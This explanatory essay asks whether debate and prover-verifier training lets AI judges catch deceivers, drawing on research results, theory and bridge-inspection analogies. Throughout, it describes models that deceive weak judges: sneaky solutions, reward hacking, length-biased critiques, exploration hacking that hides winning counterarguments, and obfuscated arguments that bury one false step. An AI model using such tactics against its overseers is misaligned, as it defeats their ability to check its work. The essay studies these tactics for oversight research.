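# Whether an arms race between judge and deceiver favors the truth

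## The contest, and four things "the truth wins" can mean

Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding outputs that a person, or a second model standing in for a person, approves of. This works only to the extent that the approver can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as systems take on longer and more technical tasks. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system that knows more, or can do more, than whoever grades it. One family of proposals addresses this problem with a contest between a judge and a deceiver. The judge reads arguments and accepts or rejects claims. The deceiver earns reward when the judge accepts a false claim, and in many versions an honest advocate earns reward by defending the true claim or attacking the false one. Researchers disagree about whether running such a contest for a long time leads to a judge that nobody can fool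 or to a deceiver that has found whatever the judge still gets wrong.

The same kind of contest arises when a town hires a reviewer to check a contractor's report that a bridge is safe. The reviewer has one afternoon and cannot repeat the survey. A rival firm, which gets the repair work if the reviewer rejects the report, points out that the load figures on page 40 belong to a different span. The reviewer then checks page 40. If the bridge is unsafe, the reviewer is the judge, the contractor is the deceiver, and the rival is the honest advocate. But the rival profits from a rejection even if the bridge is safe, and in that case the rival is the one with a reason to deceive.

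### The training loop

In the AI version, models take the places of the contractor and the rival and play the game repeatedly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, set it up at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A model writes a solution, then the same model, under a different prompt, writes a critique of it. A weaker model, the judge, reads the question, solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes go to the solution, its writer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make text that scored well more likely. The correct answers play no part in these rewards; Kenton and colleagues use them only to measure what is happening. Training therefore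 strengthens whatever wins votes, which can include text that exploits a blind spot in the judge as well as correct solutions.

Much depends on whether the deceiver faces the judge alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares consultancy, in which a solver alone addresses the judge, with debate, in which a critic joins and the judge reads the full exchange. When Kenton and colleagues left the critic out, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to correctness. With the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. But adding a critic does not always favor the truth. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long text.

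The judge in that experiment is frozen while the players train against it, so it keeps any weakness it started with. Developers can instead co-train the judge, retraining it as the players change. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school math. In each round they trained a small judge on correct and incorrect solutions, including those that players had written in earlier rounds. Then they trained a larger model to convince the judge in two roles, a "helpful" one that writes correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that writes wrong solutions. The judge reads one solution at a time, so no opponent answers the sneaky player. Co-training makes the contest an arms race in the full sense, because both the judge and the deceiver improve, but it requires someone who knows which solutions are right.

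### Soundness, completeness and equilibrium

The theory of interactive proofs describes a good judge by two properties. The judge is complete if it accepts true claims when somebody argues them properly, and sound if it rejects false claims however anyone argues them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines completeness as needing only one advocate who can always convince the judge of a true "yes", while soundness has to hold against every possible deceiver. A reviewer who rejects all reports is perfectly sound but useless to the town, because the true reports are rejected too. Kirchner and colleagues relax soundness by counting only deceivers from the same family of models as the honest player, and in their experiments only those that a limited amount of training can find.

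A best response is the strategy that scores highest against what the other player is doing now. At an equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in game theory), each player is playing a best response to the others, so none gains by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, knowing that the other will then choose its best response. For example, a reviewer who must publish her checklist before the contractors write their reports should pick the checklist that does best against contractors who have read it.

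### The claim of 2018

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, with a human deciding who won. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest player says that a small rectangle in the photograph contains a cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the liar must now answer that objection. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the honest player reveals.

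Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, concedes that no theory guarantees that training will lead to optimal play or correct statements.

Debate differs from an arms race in two ways. First, neither player is told to lie. Both may argue for the same answer, and the hope is that deception never helps a player win. Second, the judge doesn't learn as the players improve. In a small image experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand and then held it fixed, because training it alongside the players would require already knowing the truth, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. Their claim therefore compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to refute the lie within a single exchange. It doesn't imply that each successful lie will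 be harder than the last.

Somebody who says that the contest favors the truth may therefore mean any of the following:

1. Existence: there is a judge whom no deceiver can fool.
2. Incentive: at equilibrium, honesty is the best strategy.
3. Rising cost: each successful deception costs the deceiver more than the one before.
4. Arrival: actual training reaches a state in which the judge is sound and honesty pays.

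The argument that a learning judge must prevail, which needs five premises, aims at arrival. The formal results mostly concern existence and incentive.

### Existence without incentive

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a fast judge under which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. They give the example of counting primes. Alice states how many primes lie below, say, 2^100, a range too large for any judge to check number by number. She then splits her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob says which. She splits that half, Bob picks a false quarter, and after a hundred halvings they disagree about one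 number, which the judge tests for primality.

Honesty is also the better strategy in this game when both players play perfectly. But the theorem applies to a judge chosen by the mathematician, and it gives no method for turning a human or a trained model into that judge.

Anil and colleagues show what can go wrong when the judge has to learn how to judge. In their game, a prover always argues for "yes" and the judge tries to answer correctly. If a sound and complete way of judging exists and both players choose their strategies at the same time, the judge uses that method in one equilibrium. In another, the judge ignores the prover and guesses from the question alone. The prover then gains nothing by sending honest proofs, since they don't change the verdict, and the judge gains nothing by reading the messages, since they contain no proofs. A town is stuck in the same way if its reviewers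 have stopped opening reports and its contractors have therefore stopped writing careful ones. In theory, every equilibrium is sound and complete if the judge commits to a rule before the prover does and before seeing the problem. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer.

The rules of a debate can also make the correct answer lose. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which the players reveal true facts, one per turn, to a judge who updates on them perfectly. The truth wins whenever each player has at least as many turns as the question has relevant facts, but it can lose if they have fewer. Suppose the question is whether three fair coin flips produced an odd number of heads, and each player has one turn. The judge sees at most two of the flips, so the odds stay at fifty-fifty.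 Since the players score by how close their answers come to the judge's final belief, the winning answer is "fifty-fifty", even though both players know the truth and neither has told the judge anything false.

### Incentive without rising cost

Guarantees that honesty wins vary in strength. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium yields the correct answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering system is right on almost all questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that honesty be a dominant strategy, one that wins whatever the opponent does. The weaker alternative is that each way of lying has some winning reply, which may depend on the lie in a complicated way. Training toward dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable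 in practice, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. That seems plausible, since a player with a dominant strategy can learn it once and keep it, while a player who relies on tailored replies may have to relearn them each time the liar changes tactics.

None of these guarantees ensures that lying is difficult away from equilibrium, as an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues shows. They prove that, if the players could be any function at all, an equilibrium in which the judge commits first exists exactly when the judge is sound and complete. The "sneaky" player, which is assigned to deceive, then cannot convince the judge, and this is as close as such a game can come to rewarding honesty. One of the reward rules they tried closely fits the theorem's conditions. It gave the sneaky player the judge's score for a wrong solution and a fixed penalty for a right one. If each retraining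 of the judge had made deception harder, the sneaky player should have needed more training steps each time to become convincing, but the number fell between round 1 and round 3.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the judge could tell them apart by style and learned little about correctness. They also acknowledge that they may not have tuned these runs well. The rule that did make deception harder departs from the theorem's assumptions, because it gives the same penalty to every solution that the judge scores below average, whether or not the solution is correct.

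### Rising cost without arrival

Under that flat penalty, freshly trained sneaky players took longer to find an exploit against judges from later rounds. A judge pretrained with a hundredth of the solver's computing power withstood every attack after the initial round for the full 8,000 training steps that the attacks ran. A judge pretrained with a thousandth still failed against two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. This is decent evidence that deceiving the judge gets harder over the rounds, at least with these attacks. It is weaker evidence that training eventually produces a judge that no sneaky player can fool because, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, there is no simple way to test a judge against every sneaky player that the same family of models could produce.

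Each exploit can also take more computing than the last without exploits ever becoming infeasible. If the nth exploit takes 2 − 1/n days of computing, the time keeps rising but never reaches two days.

Training can fail to reach an equilibrium for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to lie. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The developer would have to defend two separate claims, that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that the system makes few mistakes at such equilibria. One obstacle to reaching equilibrium is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning counterarguments so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know a robust way to rule it out. Irving and colleagues (2018) worried instead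 that honest players might forget how to expose lies, which would allow lying to return.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise the more basic objection that earlier theory mostly analyzes players who already know how the judge decides. Real players have to learn this from verdicts, and a winning strategy can exist even if no one can find it. They construct cases in which opposing players cannot learn the right answers at all, although cooperating players learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

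Errors by the judge make learning harder still, even for players who cooperate. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that players can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A judge who errs in one round out of a hundred could therefore leave the players wrong several times as often as the judge, however long they train.

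## The argument that a learning judge must prevail

Time would seem to favor a judge that learns. Whenever the deceiver wins with a false claim, it reveals something that the judge gets wrong, and the judge can correct the error before the next round. The deceiver then needs a new trick, while an honest advocate can go on using the same sound arguments. If each correction rules out enough tricks, the deceiver should eventually run out of them. The argument needs five premises:

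1. Refutability: every false claim has a refutation that the judge can follow, and no objection to a true claim survives a reply.
2. Affordability: some player in the game can find the refutation, or the reply, at a cost it can bear.
3. Feedback: the judge learns when it has accepted a false claim or rejected a true one.
4. Progress: each correction removes more errors than the deceiver's next search can find.
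5. Retention: an error stays corrected.

Suppose a contractor gets a false safety report past the town's reviewer by quoting load figures for a different span. A rival can spot the mismatch in an afternoon, and the town finds out that the report was false. The reviewer then starts comparing span numbers in every report, which stops other false reports that use the same trick. She still compares them five years later. All five premises hold in this story, and the contractor is worse off after each success. If the reviewer had only resolved to reject that one report, the contractor could have changed a few figures and succeeded with the same trick again.

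Irving and colleagues claimed in 2018 that lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim that nearly combines the premises of refutability and affordability. The other three premises are about learning, and the mathematics of online learning gives them their strongest form.

### A ceiling on the number of mistakes

In online learning, a learner predicts the answers to a series of questions and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. The theory makes no assumption about where the questions come from. An adversary may choose each one after studying all the learner's earlier answers, just as a deceiver chooses its next claim based on what the judge has accepted so far.

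*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge with a low error rate on randomly drawn arguments offers little security against repeated attempts. A system told that step 4 of its argument is wrong can replace that step, and keep doing so until the judge accepts. The accepted argument may look nothing like the ones used to measure the judge's error rate.

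A small example illustrates the online guarantee. Suppose a town has eight candidate reviewers and knows that one of them never errs, but not which one. It polls all eight on each report and goes with the majority. If the verdict turns out to be wrong, at least four reviewers voted for it, and the town dismisses everyone who did, leaving at most four. After a second mistake at most two remain, and after a third only the reviewer who never errs. The town therefore makes at most three mistakes, whatever reports the contractors submit.

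Computer scientists call this method the halving algorithm. With N candidates, at most N/2^M of them survive M mistakes. The perfect candidate always survives, so N/2^M is at least 1 and M is at most log2 N. With about a million candidates, the judge makes at most 20 mistakes.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove the same bound for judges of step-by-step reasoning. Their judge reads an argument one step at a time and either accepts the whole argument or identifies the first faulty step. A majority vote of the surviving candidates decides each step, and an expert then reveals where the first fault was. They also construct a family of candidates on which every learner's expected number of mistakes is at least proportional to log N, so no method can do much better on every family.

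This theorem favors the judge about as much as a theorem could. The expert supplies the feedback. Each mistake eliminates half of the remaining candidates, however hard the deceiver searches, and eliminated candidates never return, so progress and retention are guaranteed. The theorem also takes refutability and affordability for granted by assuming that one candidate is perfect, meaning that it can already tell true claims from false ones using whatever arguments reach it.

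But the bound on mistakes can be very high. A neural network computes its verdicts from numerical parameters, and each setting of the parameters is a different candidate judge. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) settings, so the bound permits 16 billion mistakes. A deceiver that fooled the judge once a second would need about 500 years to reach that number.

Counting the settings of a billion-parameter network gives only an upper limit on its mistakes. The true figure could be much lower, since many settings give the same verdicts. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) defines the exact figure, the Littlestone dimension, as the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee against an adaptive adversary. It is hard to calculate even for very simple judges. The paper gives it for judges that accept any point between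 two unknown endpoints on a line of separate points. The natural method waits for a true example and then searches for both endpoints by repeated halving. For 50,847 of the line lengths below 100,000, an adversary can force that method into one more mistake than necessary.

Nobody can run the halving algorithm on such a network either, because it would have to compute the verdict of every surviving parameter setting on every claim. Developers instead keep one network and slightly adjust its parameters to reduce its error on recent examples. The proof doesn't cover that procedure, and the procedure doesn't prevent old errors from coming back.

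The bound also limits how many mistakes the judge makes, but not when it makes them. A judge that has gone ten thousand rounds without an error may have become perfect, or it may have seen only easy claims. A deceiver that knows of a remaining flaw could wait to exploit it until a claim matters.

### The price of never accepting a falsehood

The twenty mistakes in the example of a million candidates include both false claims accepted and true claims rejected. The harm from each kind can differ greatly, since the town loses some time if it wrongly rejects a report but may lose a bridge if it wrongly accepts one.

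The town could protect itself by rejecting every report to which any surviving reviewer objects. No false report would get through, because the perfect reviewer is among the survivors. But each true report that the town rejects may eliminate only one reviewer instead of half of them. Balcan and colleagues show in *Verify to Amplify* that, with N candidate reviewers, such a judge can make as many as N − 1 mistakes. In their example, one argument is false, and each candidate rejects a different argument while accepting all the others. With a million candidates, the cautious judge may wrongly reject 999,999 true arguments before it identifies the false one. A judge that tolerates one deception can accept everything until the false argument turns up. After that one mistake, it knows which argument to reject.

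They also bound the cases in between. With N candidates and a judge that may accept at most k false claims, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which there are at most N ways to choose k + 1 or fewer things out of m. For a million candidates, the limit is 999,999 mistakes if the judge may never accept a false claim, 1,413 if it may accept one, and 181 if it may accept two. So the figure of 20 applies to a judge that can tolerate accepting several false claims, and the guarantee is far weaker where accepting even one would be catastrophic.

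Some kinds of claim avoid this trade-off. Balcan and colleagues describe a river-crossing puzzle in which a farmer ferries items across in a small boat and unknown rules forbid certain moves. The judge keeps a list of moves it knows to be legal and accepts only solutions made up of them, so it never accepts an illegal solution and the deceiver never wins. Whenever the judge wrongly rejects a legal solution, it adds at least one move to the list. It therefore makes no more mistakes than there are legal moves, which still meets the log2 N bound. This works because the judge can check each move separately, and a legal move stays legal in every solution where it appears. Arguments with this structure suit a learning judge very well, but some arguments lack it because their steps look fine individually and fail in combination.

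### When no candidate is perfect

Suppose five of the eight reviewers cannot recognize a forged soil test and the other three never check span numbers. A contractor submits a report with a forged soil test. The majority accepts it, and the town dismisses those five. He then submits a report with the wrong span, and the town has to dismiss the remaining three. The proof assumed that one candidate would always survive, so it does not apply here.

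The town could instead keep all eight and halve a reviewer's voting weight each time she is wrong. Whenever the weighted vote errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side and gets cut in half, so the total falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. A reviewer who has made m mistakes still has a weight of 1/2^m. The total can't be smaller than that, which gives

N × (3/4)^M ≥ (1/2)^m, and therefore M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log2 N).

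The town makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as its best reviewer, plus a constant. If there are a million reviewers and the best one makes 1,000 mistakes, the town makes at most about 2,460.

This guarantee is useful in ordinary forecasting, where nobody chooses the questions to exploit the best forecaster's errors. But a deceiver chooses the claims and so influences m. The contractor can alternate between forged soil tests and wrong spans. After the first forged test, the five reviewers who missed it have a combined weight of 2.5, against 3 for the others. The three now outvote the five and miss the wrong span, which reduces their weight to 1.5. The five then outweigh the three again and miss the next forged test. The contractor wins every round, although each reviewer is wrong only half the time. This is consistent with the ceiling, since 2.41 times half the rounds is more than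 all of them.

Even imperfect reviewers could reject every false report by majority vote if their blind spots differed so much that no false report could get past more than three of the eight. The result depends on how much the blind spots overlap, and judges built from the same model or trained on the same text probably share many of them.

A developer can also widen the family of candidates in the hope of including a perfect judge. Doubling the number of candidates raises the maximum number of mistakes by only one, but the wider family may still lack a judge that can recognize every false claim. In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues describe the usual fallback of aiming only to match the best judge in the family. That is a modest aim against a deceiver, because even the best judge may have a weakness that the deceiver can use every time.

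### A cutoff on a line

Even if a family contains a perfect judge, there may be no upper bound on the number of mistakes a learning judge makes. Suppose every claim a reviewer sees has the form "this type of bridge can carry a truck of x tonnes." The claim is true if x is below 30 and false otherwise, but she knows only that the cutoff lies somewhere between 0 and 100. She accepts claims below the midpoint of the range she still considers possible, rejects the rest, and learns the truth after each verdict.

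| Possible range for the limit | She accepts below | Claim | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 49 | accepts | false, by 19 tonnes |
| 0 to 49 | 24.5 | 29 | rejects | true |
| 29 to 49 | 39 | 38 | accepts | false, by 8 tonnes |
| 29 to 38 | 33.5 | 33 | accepts | false, by 3 tonnes |
| 29 to 33 | 31 | 30.5 | accepts | false, by half a tonne |

Each mistake cuts the range by at least half. After the first one the reviewer becomes too strict, and no false claim can get past her until an honest contractor with a 29-tonne truck corrects her. She could instead choose to accept only weights she knows to be safe. Nobody would deceive her again, but honest contractors could then correct her endlessly by tiny amounts, at 29.1 tonnes, then 29.11, and so on.

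Whenever the judge's dividing line is above the true limit, the deceiver can submit a number between the two. The judge's mistakes can therefore continue forever, even though every correction halves the remaining uncertainty. The progress premise fails here because each correction rules out a long stretch of errors but leaves infinitely many in the stretch that remains, and the deceiver needs only one of them. Corrections do help the judge by forcing successful lies ever closer to the truth.

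How reassuring this is depends partly on how precisely the deceiver can choose its counterexamples. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, observe that the endless sequence requires infinite precision, because each new counterexample takes one more bit to write down. They therefore limit the deceiver to points where the judge is wrong throughout a margin τ on either side. On a line of length B, the deceiver can then force at most log2(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down. For weights up to 100 tonnes, a margin of one kilogram allows 15 mistakes, and a margin of one gram, which is a thousand times finer, allows 25.

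A little noise helps the judge in a similar way. *Online Learning* (2011) treats half-spaces, which extend cutoffs to claims described by several numbers. If chance shifts each of the adversary's choices very slightly, the learner's extra mistakes over the best fixed cutoff grow only a little faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so they shrink toward zero as a share of all rounds. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, prove guarantees of this kind for much broader families. They note that neural networks, like cutoffs, have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The figure of 16 billion above was finite only because each parameter had 16 bits.

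Noise would less clearly hinder a deceiver that writes text, because the deceiver chooses every character. A developer might have to add the noise, for example by showing the judge a paraphrase, but a paraphrase can lose the detail that a true claim depends on.

A lie that is close to the truth can also do as much harm as a large one. A bridge that fails at 30 tonnes will collapse under a 30.5-tonne truck, so overstating its limit even slightly can be dangerous. In a computer program, a single wrong character can open a security hole. An error of half a percent in the bridge's estimated cost, however, would hardly matter, and a judge that limited the deceiver to such errors would effectively have won. Most arguments can't be arranged along a line, so a deceiver that can get away only with near misses may still have many to choose from, and it can choose the most damaging.

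### Why it matters who moves first

The mistake bound concerns a judge's errors round by round, while the order-of-moves theorem for prover-verifier games concerns where the contest ends if both players choose their strategies perfectly. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of their game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players learn the question.

In four of the eight versions, the judge knows the question before choosing its rule. It can then do perfectly well by always saying yes or always saying no, whichever suits that question, so it has no reason to check anything. A useless judge can also be part of an equilibrium if the prover commits first or both choose at once. In the remaining two versions, the judge commits before it knows the question and the prover then responds. Every equilibrium in these versions has a complete and sound judge, and every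 such judge forms an equilibrium with a prover that sends it valid proofs.

For the second half, a complete and sound judge makes no errors, so it can't improve, and the prover already wins every case it can win. For the first half, suppose the judge has committed to a flawed rule. When the prover responds as well as it can, the judge either accepts a false "yes" or rejects some true "yes" whatever proof it is given. If the judge had committed to a perfect rule instead, the prover's best response would have been to send valid proofs wherever they exist, and the judge would have made no errors. So the flawed rule was not the judge's best choice, and the situation was not an equilibrium.

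That comparison is possible only if a perfect rule is among the judge's options, which Anil and colleagues assume from the start. In effect, the theorem shows that a judge who picks the best rule available, knowing that the prover will exploit any flaw, will pick a perfect one if there is one. The judge therefore has the right incentive, which matters because six of the eight versions fail to provide it. But the theorem does not show that a perfect rule exists for a given judge, or that training would find it.

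Kirchner and colleagues prove a version with looser conditions on how the game rewards the players. Their proof assumes that the judge makes no errors at equilibrium. This is harmless if the judge can be any function, because one of those functions accepts exactly the correct solutions. It is a large assumption about a judge of limited ability, and oversight is a problem only because judges are limited.

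A town that must publish one of two checklists shows what can happen without it. One checklist catches forged soil tests and the other catches wrong span numbers. Contractors read the published one and cheat in the way it misses, so the town picks the checklist whose failures do it less harm. Neither side can do better, so this is an equilibrium in which the judge, the town, moves first and is unsound. Tossing a coin to choose the checklist after the reports are in would still let half of the false reports through.

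Even when a perfect rule exists, the players have to find it. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Their training aims only for an approximate, local equilibrium, one that small changes would not improve. Anil and colleagues found that computing how the prover would respond to each change in the judge took too much processing power, so in their simulations they trained for the version in which both players choose at once.

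Training provably reaches the right outcome in one toy problem, where the judge must decide whether a hidden bit is 1. The prover sees the bit and can send either its true value or one of several blank messages, but never the wrong value. The message "1" therefore always accompanies a real 1, and the judge learns to trust it. A prover whose bit is 1 then does better by sending "1" than by sending a blank. As more of these provers send "1", a growing share of blanks comes from provers whose bit is 0, so the judge trusts blanks less and the advantage of sending "1" grows. If every message has some chance of being sent at the start and the judge learns much faster than the prover, then by the end of training the prover sends "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the judge reliably accepts that message and almost nothing else.

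Here the judge prevails through ordinary training rather than by polling every candidate. The result depends on the rule that a prover holding a 0 cannot send a 1. Contractors have no such rule and can put a safe load figure in a report on an unsafe bridge. The figure will look like any other until somebody shows that it is false.

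## Whether every falsehood has a refutation that someone can find

A false load figure stops helping the contractor once somebody shows the reviewer that it is false. Under the premises of refutability and affordability, this is always possible with resources that some player has. People often defend these premises by saying that checking an answer is easier than producing one. That is true of many problems, but it doesn't determine who wins an arms race, because a deceiver and an honest advocate have different tasks.

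### Four tasks in one question

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is a prime number. It gives rise to four tasks:

1. Producing a true answer: discovering that 8,051 is 83 × 97.
2. Checking an answer: multiplying 83 by 97 to see whether the result is 8,051.
3. Finding a flaw: a deceiver says that 8,051 is prime and submits 24 lines, one for each prime up to 89, each stating that the prime does not divide 8,051. (A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.) Somebody has to notice that the line about 83 is false.
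4. Forging an argument: writing those 24 lines, which takes no arithmetic beyond a list of primes.

Computer scientists use the classes P and NP to compare producing an answer with checking it. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in such a time. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with supervision, where a person can demonstrate some tasks but can only judge the results of others, such as a robot's backflip.

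If the judge can carry out the whole check, though, a deceiver cannot succeed. A false pair of factors fails the multiplication however well someone argues for it. An arms race begins when the judge can carry out only part of the check, and its outcome then depends on whether finding a flaw takes more work than introducing one. In this example, finding the flaw means finding a factor, which is as hard as producing the answer, while introducing the flaw takes almost no work. A reviewer can still test 24 lines in a few minutes. With a number hundreds of digits long, the deceiver would make claims about whole ranges of possible factors, and the false claim could be impossible for anyone to find.

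Recent measurements of language models also compare producing answers with checking them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) has a model answer each question many times and a checker choose one of the answers. Suppose at least one answer is right for 90 questions out of 100, and the checker chooses a right one for 70. The gap is then 20 percentage points. A perfect checker would reduce it to zero, so a large gap in this sense indicates a weak checker.

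Other researchers use the same name for a model's advantage at verifying answers over generating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that this advantage is robust for factual questions, but only when the model's exposure to the facts in training falls within a certain range. An earlier study found no advantage on a set of factual questions, and *The Future of Facts* attributes this to facts that had left that range. It also cites work in which models were better at generating than at verifying on a different kind of task, and a theory that repeated self-improvement makes the two abilities converge. If that theory is right, a judge built from the same model as the players could lose any advantage it began with.

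All of these results concern a model's ordinary attempts, so they say little about arguments forged to get past the checker.

### Claims that no single example refutes

Whether a short refutation exists depends on the logical form of the claim. "This program never crashes" is a claim about every input, so one crashing input refutes it, and the judge can run the program on that input to check. But no single input refutes "some input crashes this program." A critic could try a thousand inputs without a crash, and the claim might still be true. If the program takes a 64-bit number, it has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

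Debate makes each side defend a claim, so a player who says that some input crashes a program has to name one. If the program never crashes, any input she names will run normally, and the judge needs only one run to see that. Her opponent doesn't have to prove anything about the remaining inputs.

The same approach works for claims with several layers. Suppose Alice says that the town can close one lane of a bridge so that no truck will bring it down. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(x, y), where x is the closed lane, y is a truck, and H is the test that the bridge must pass. Alice names the lane, Bob names the truck, and the judge runs the test. If Alice is right, there is a lane that passes with every truck Bob could name. If she is wrong, then whichever lane she names, there is a truck that makes the bridge fail. Each further "there is" or "for every" adds a turn, which is how Irving and colleagues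 prove their theorem about PSPACE.

Ordinary disagreements also have layers of rebuttal. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob replies that Bali is better. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have wrongly chosen Alaska.

If players must name examples, a player who is right can still lose, because she can know that something exists without being able to produce it. For example, a tester may have a log that proves a program crashed but no record of the input that caused the crash.

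The refutability premise also requires that objections to true claims fail. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on why debate might work, calls a reply that exposes a bad argument a "defeater" and assumes that every bad argument has one, including every bad defeater. It proposes giving a player 1 point for convincingly defeating the previous argument and taking away 2 points if the other player then convincingly defeats hers. If the chance of that is p, her expected gain from objecting is 1 − 2p, which is positive only when p is below one half. Honest players do well under this rule if lies usually meet convincing replies and true objections usually don't.

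But a fallible judge might find some objection convincing against every argument, true or false. The essay accepts that honesty may then be only one equilibrium among several. In a later edit, its author concedes that if a dishonest player can always continue the argument, a human judge has no way to tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The author falls back on a weaker and more plausible assumption, that convincing lies may always exist but be harder to find during training. The outcome then depends on how hard they are to find.

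### Cornering a liar about primes

The prime-counting debate shows how little work a refutation can require of the judge. In this debate, a player must keep splitting any count that her opponent disputes. There are 25 primes up to 100, with 15 in the lower half and 10 in the upper. Suppose the deceiver says there are 26 and claims 11 in the upper half. At each step, the honest advocate disputes a false count.

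| Range in dispute | Her count | True count | How she divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 98–99, 0 at 100 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 98, 1 at 99 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | |

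She ends up claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge has done seven additions and tested one number, instead of testing a hundred. The same method settles disputes about long computations. One player states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point, and the other says which half of the computation went wrong.

The honest advocate, however, has to know the true count for each half. That is easy up to 100. According to Irving and colleagues, the number of steps in the best known method grows roughly with the square root of the range. Counting the primes up to 2^100 would therefore take around 2^50 steps, or about a million billion, which is a lot of computation but possible. Counting them up to 2^300 would take around 2^150, which is far beyond any computer. The judge would still need only 300 additions and one test. So a refutation that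 the judge could follow exists in both cases, but in the larger one nobody has the computing power to find it. The theorem about PSPACE avoids this problem by giving the players unlimited computing power.

### One false step among a hundred

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question, so they needed the debaters' help. The researchers had changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater made a vague statement, the opponent could question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to that point, which made it harder for the debater to change the statement's meaning later. But dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate,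 and the researchers had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing any factor. The deceiver says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest advocate knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, and the deceiver doesn't know either. If the advocate guesses that one claim is false, the deceiver splits the range it covers in two, and the advocate has to guess again.

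Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that require factoring. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could not find a feature that separated obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They worked out two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already had around 30 statements. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final statement.

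They also give a general recipe for hiding a false statement. Suppose the bridge is unsafe, and nobody knows whether the soil under its north pier is clay. The contractor makes two statements, "the soil is clay" and "if the soil is clay, the bridge is safe." If the soil isn't clay, the first statement is false. If it is clay, the second is false, because the bridge is unsafe. (In logic, a conditional is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false.) So exactly one statement is false, and nobody knows which. The contractor then defends each statement with two more built the same way, using other facts that nobody knows. That leaves one false statement among four, and after seven rounds there is one among 128.

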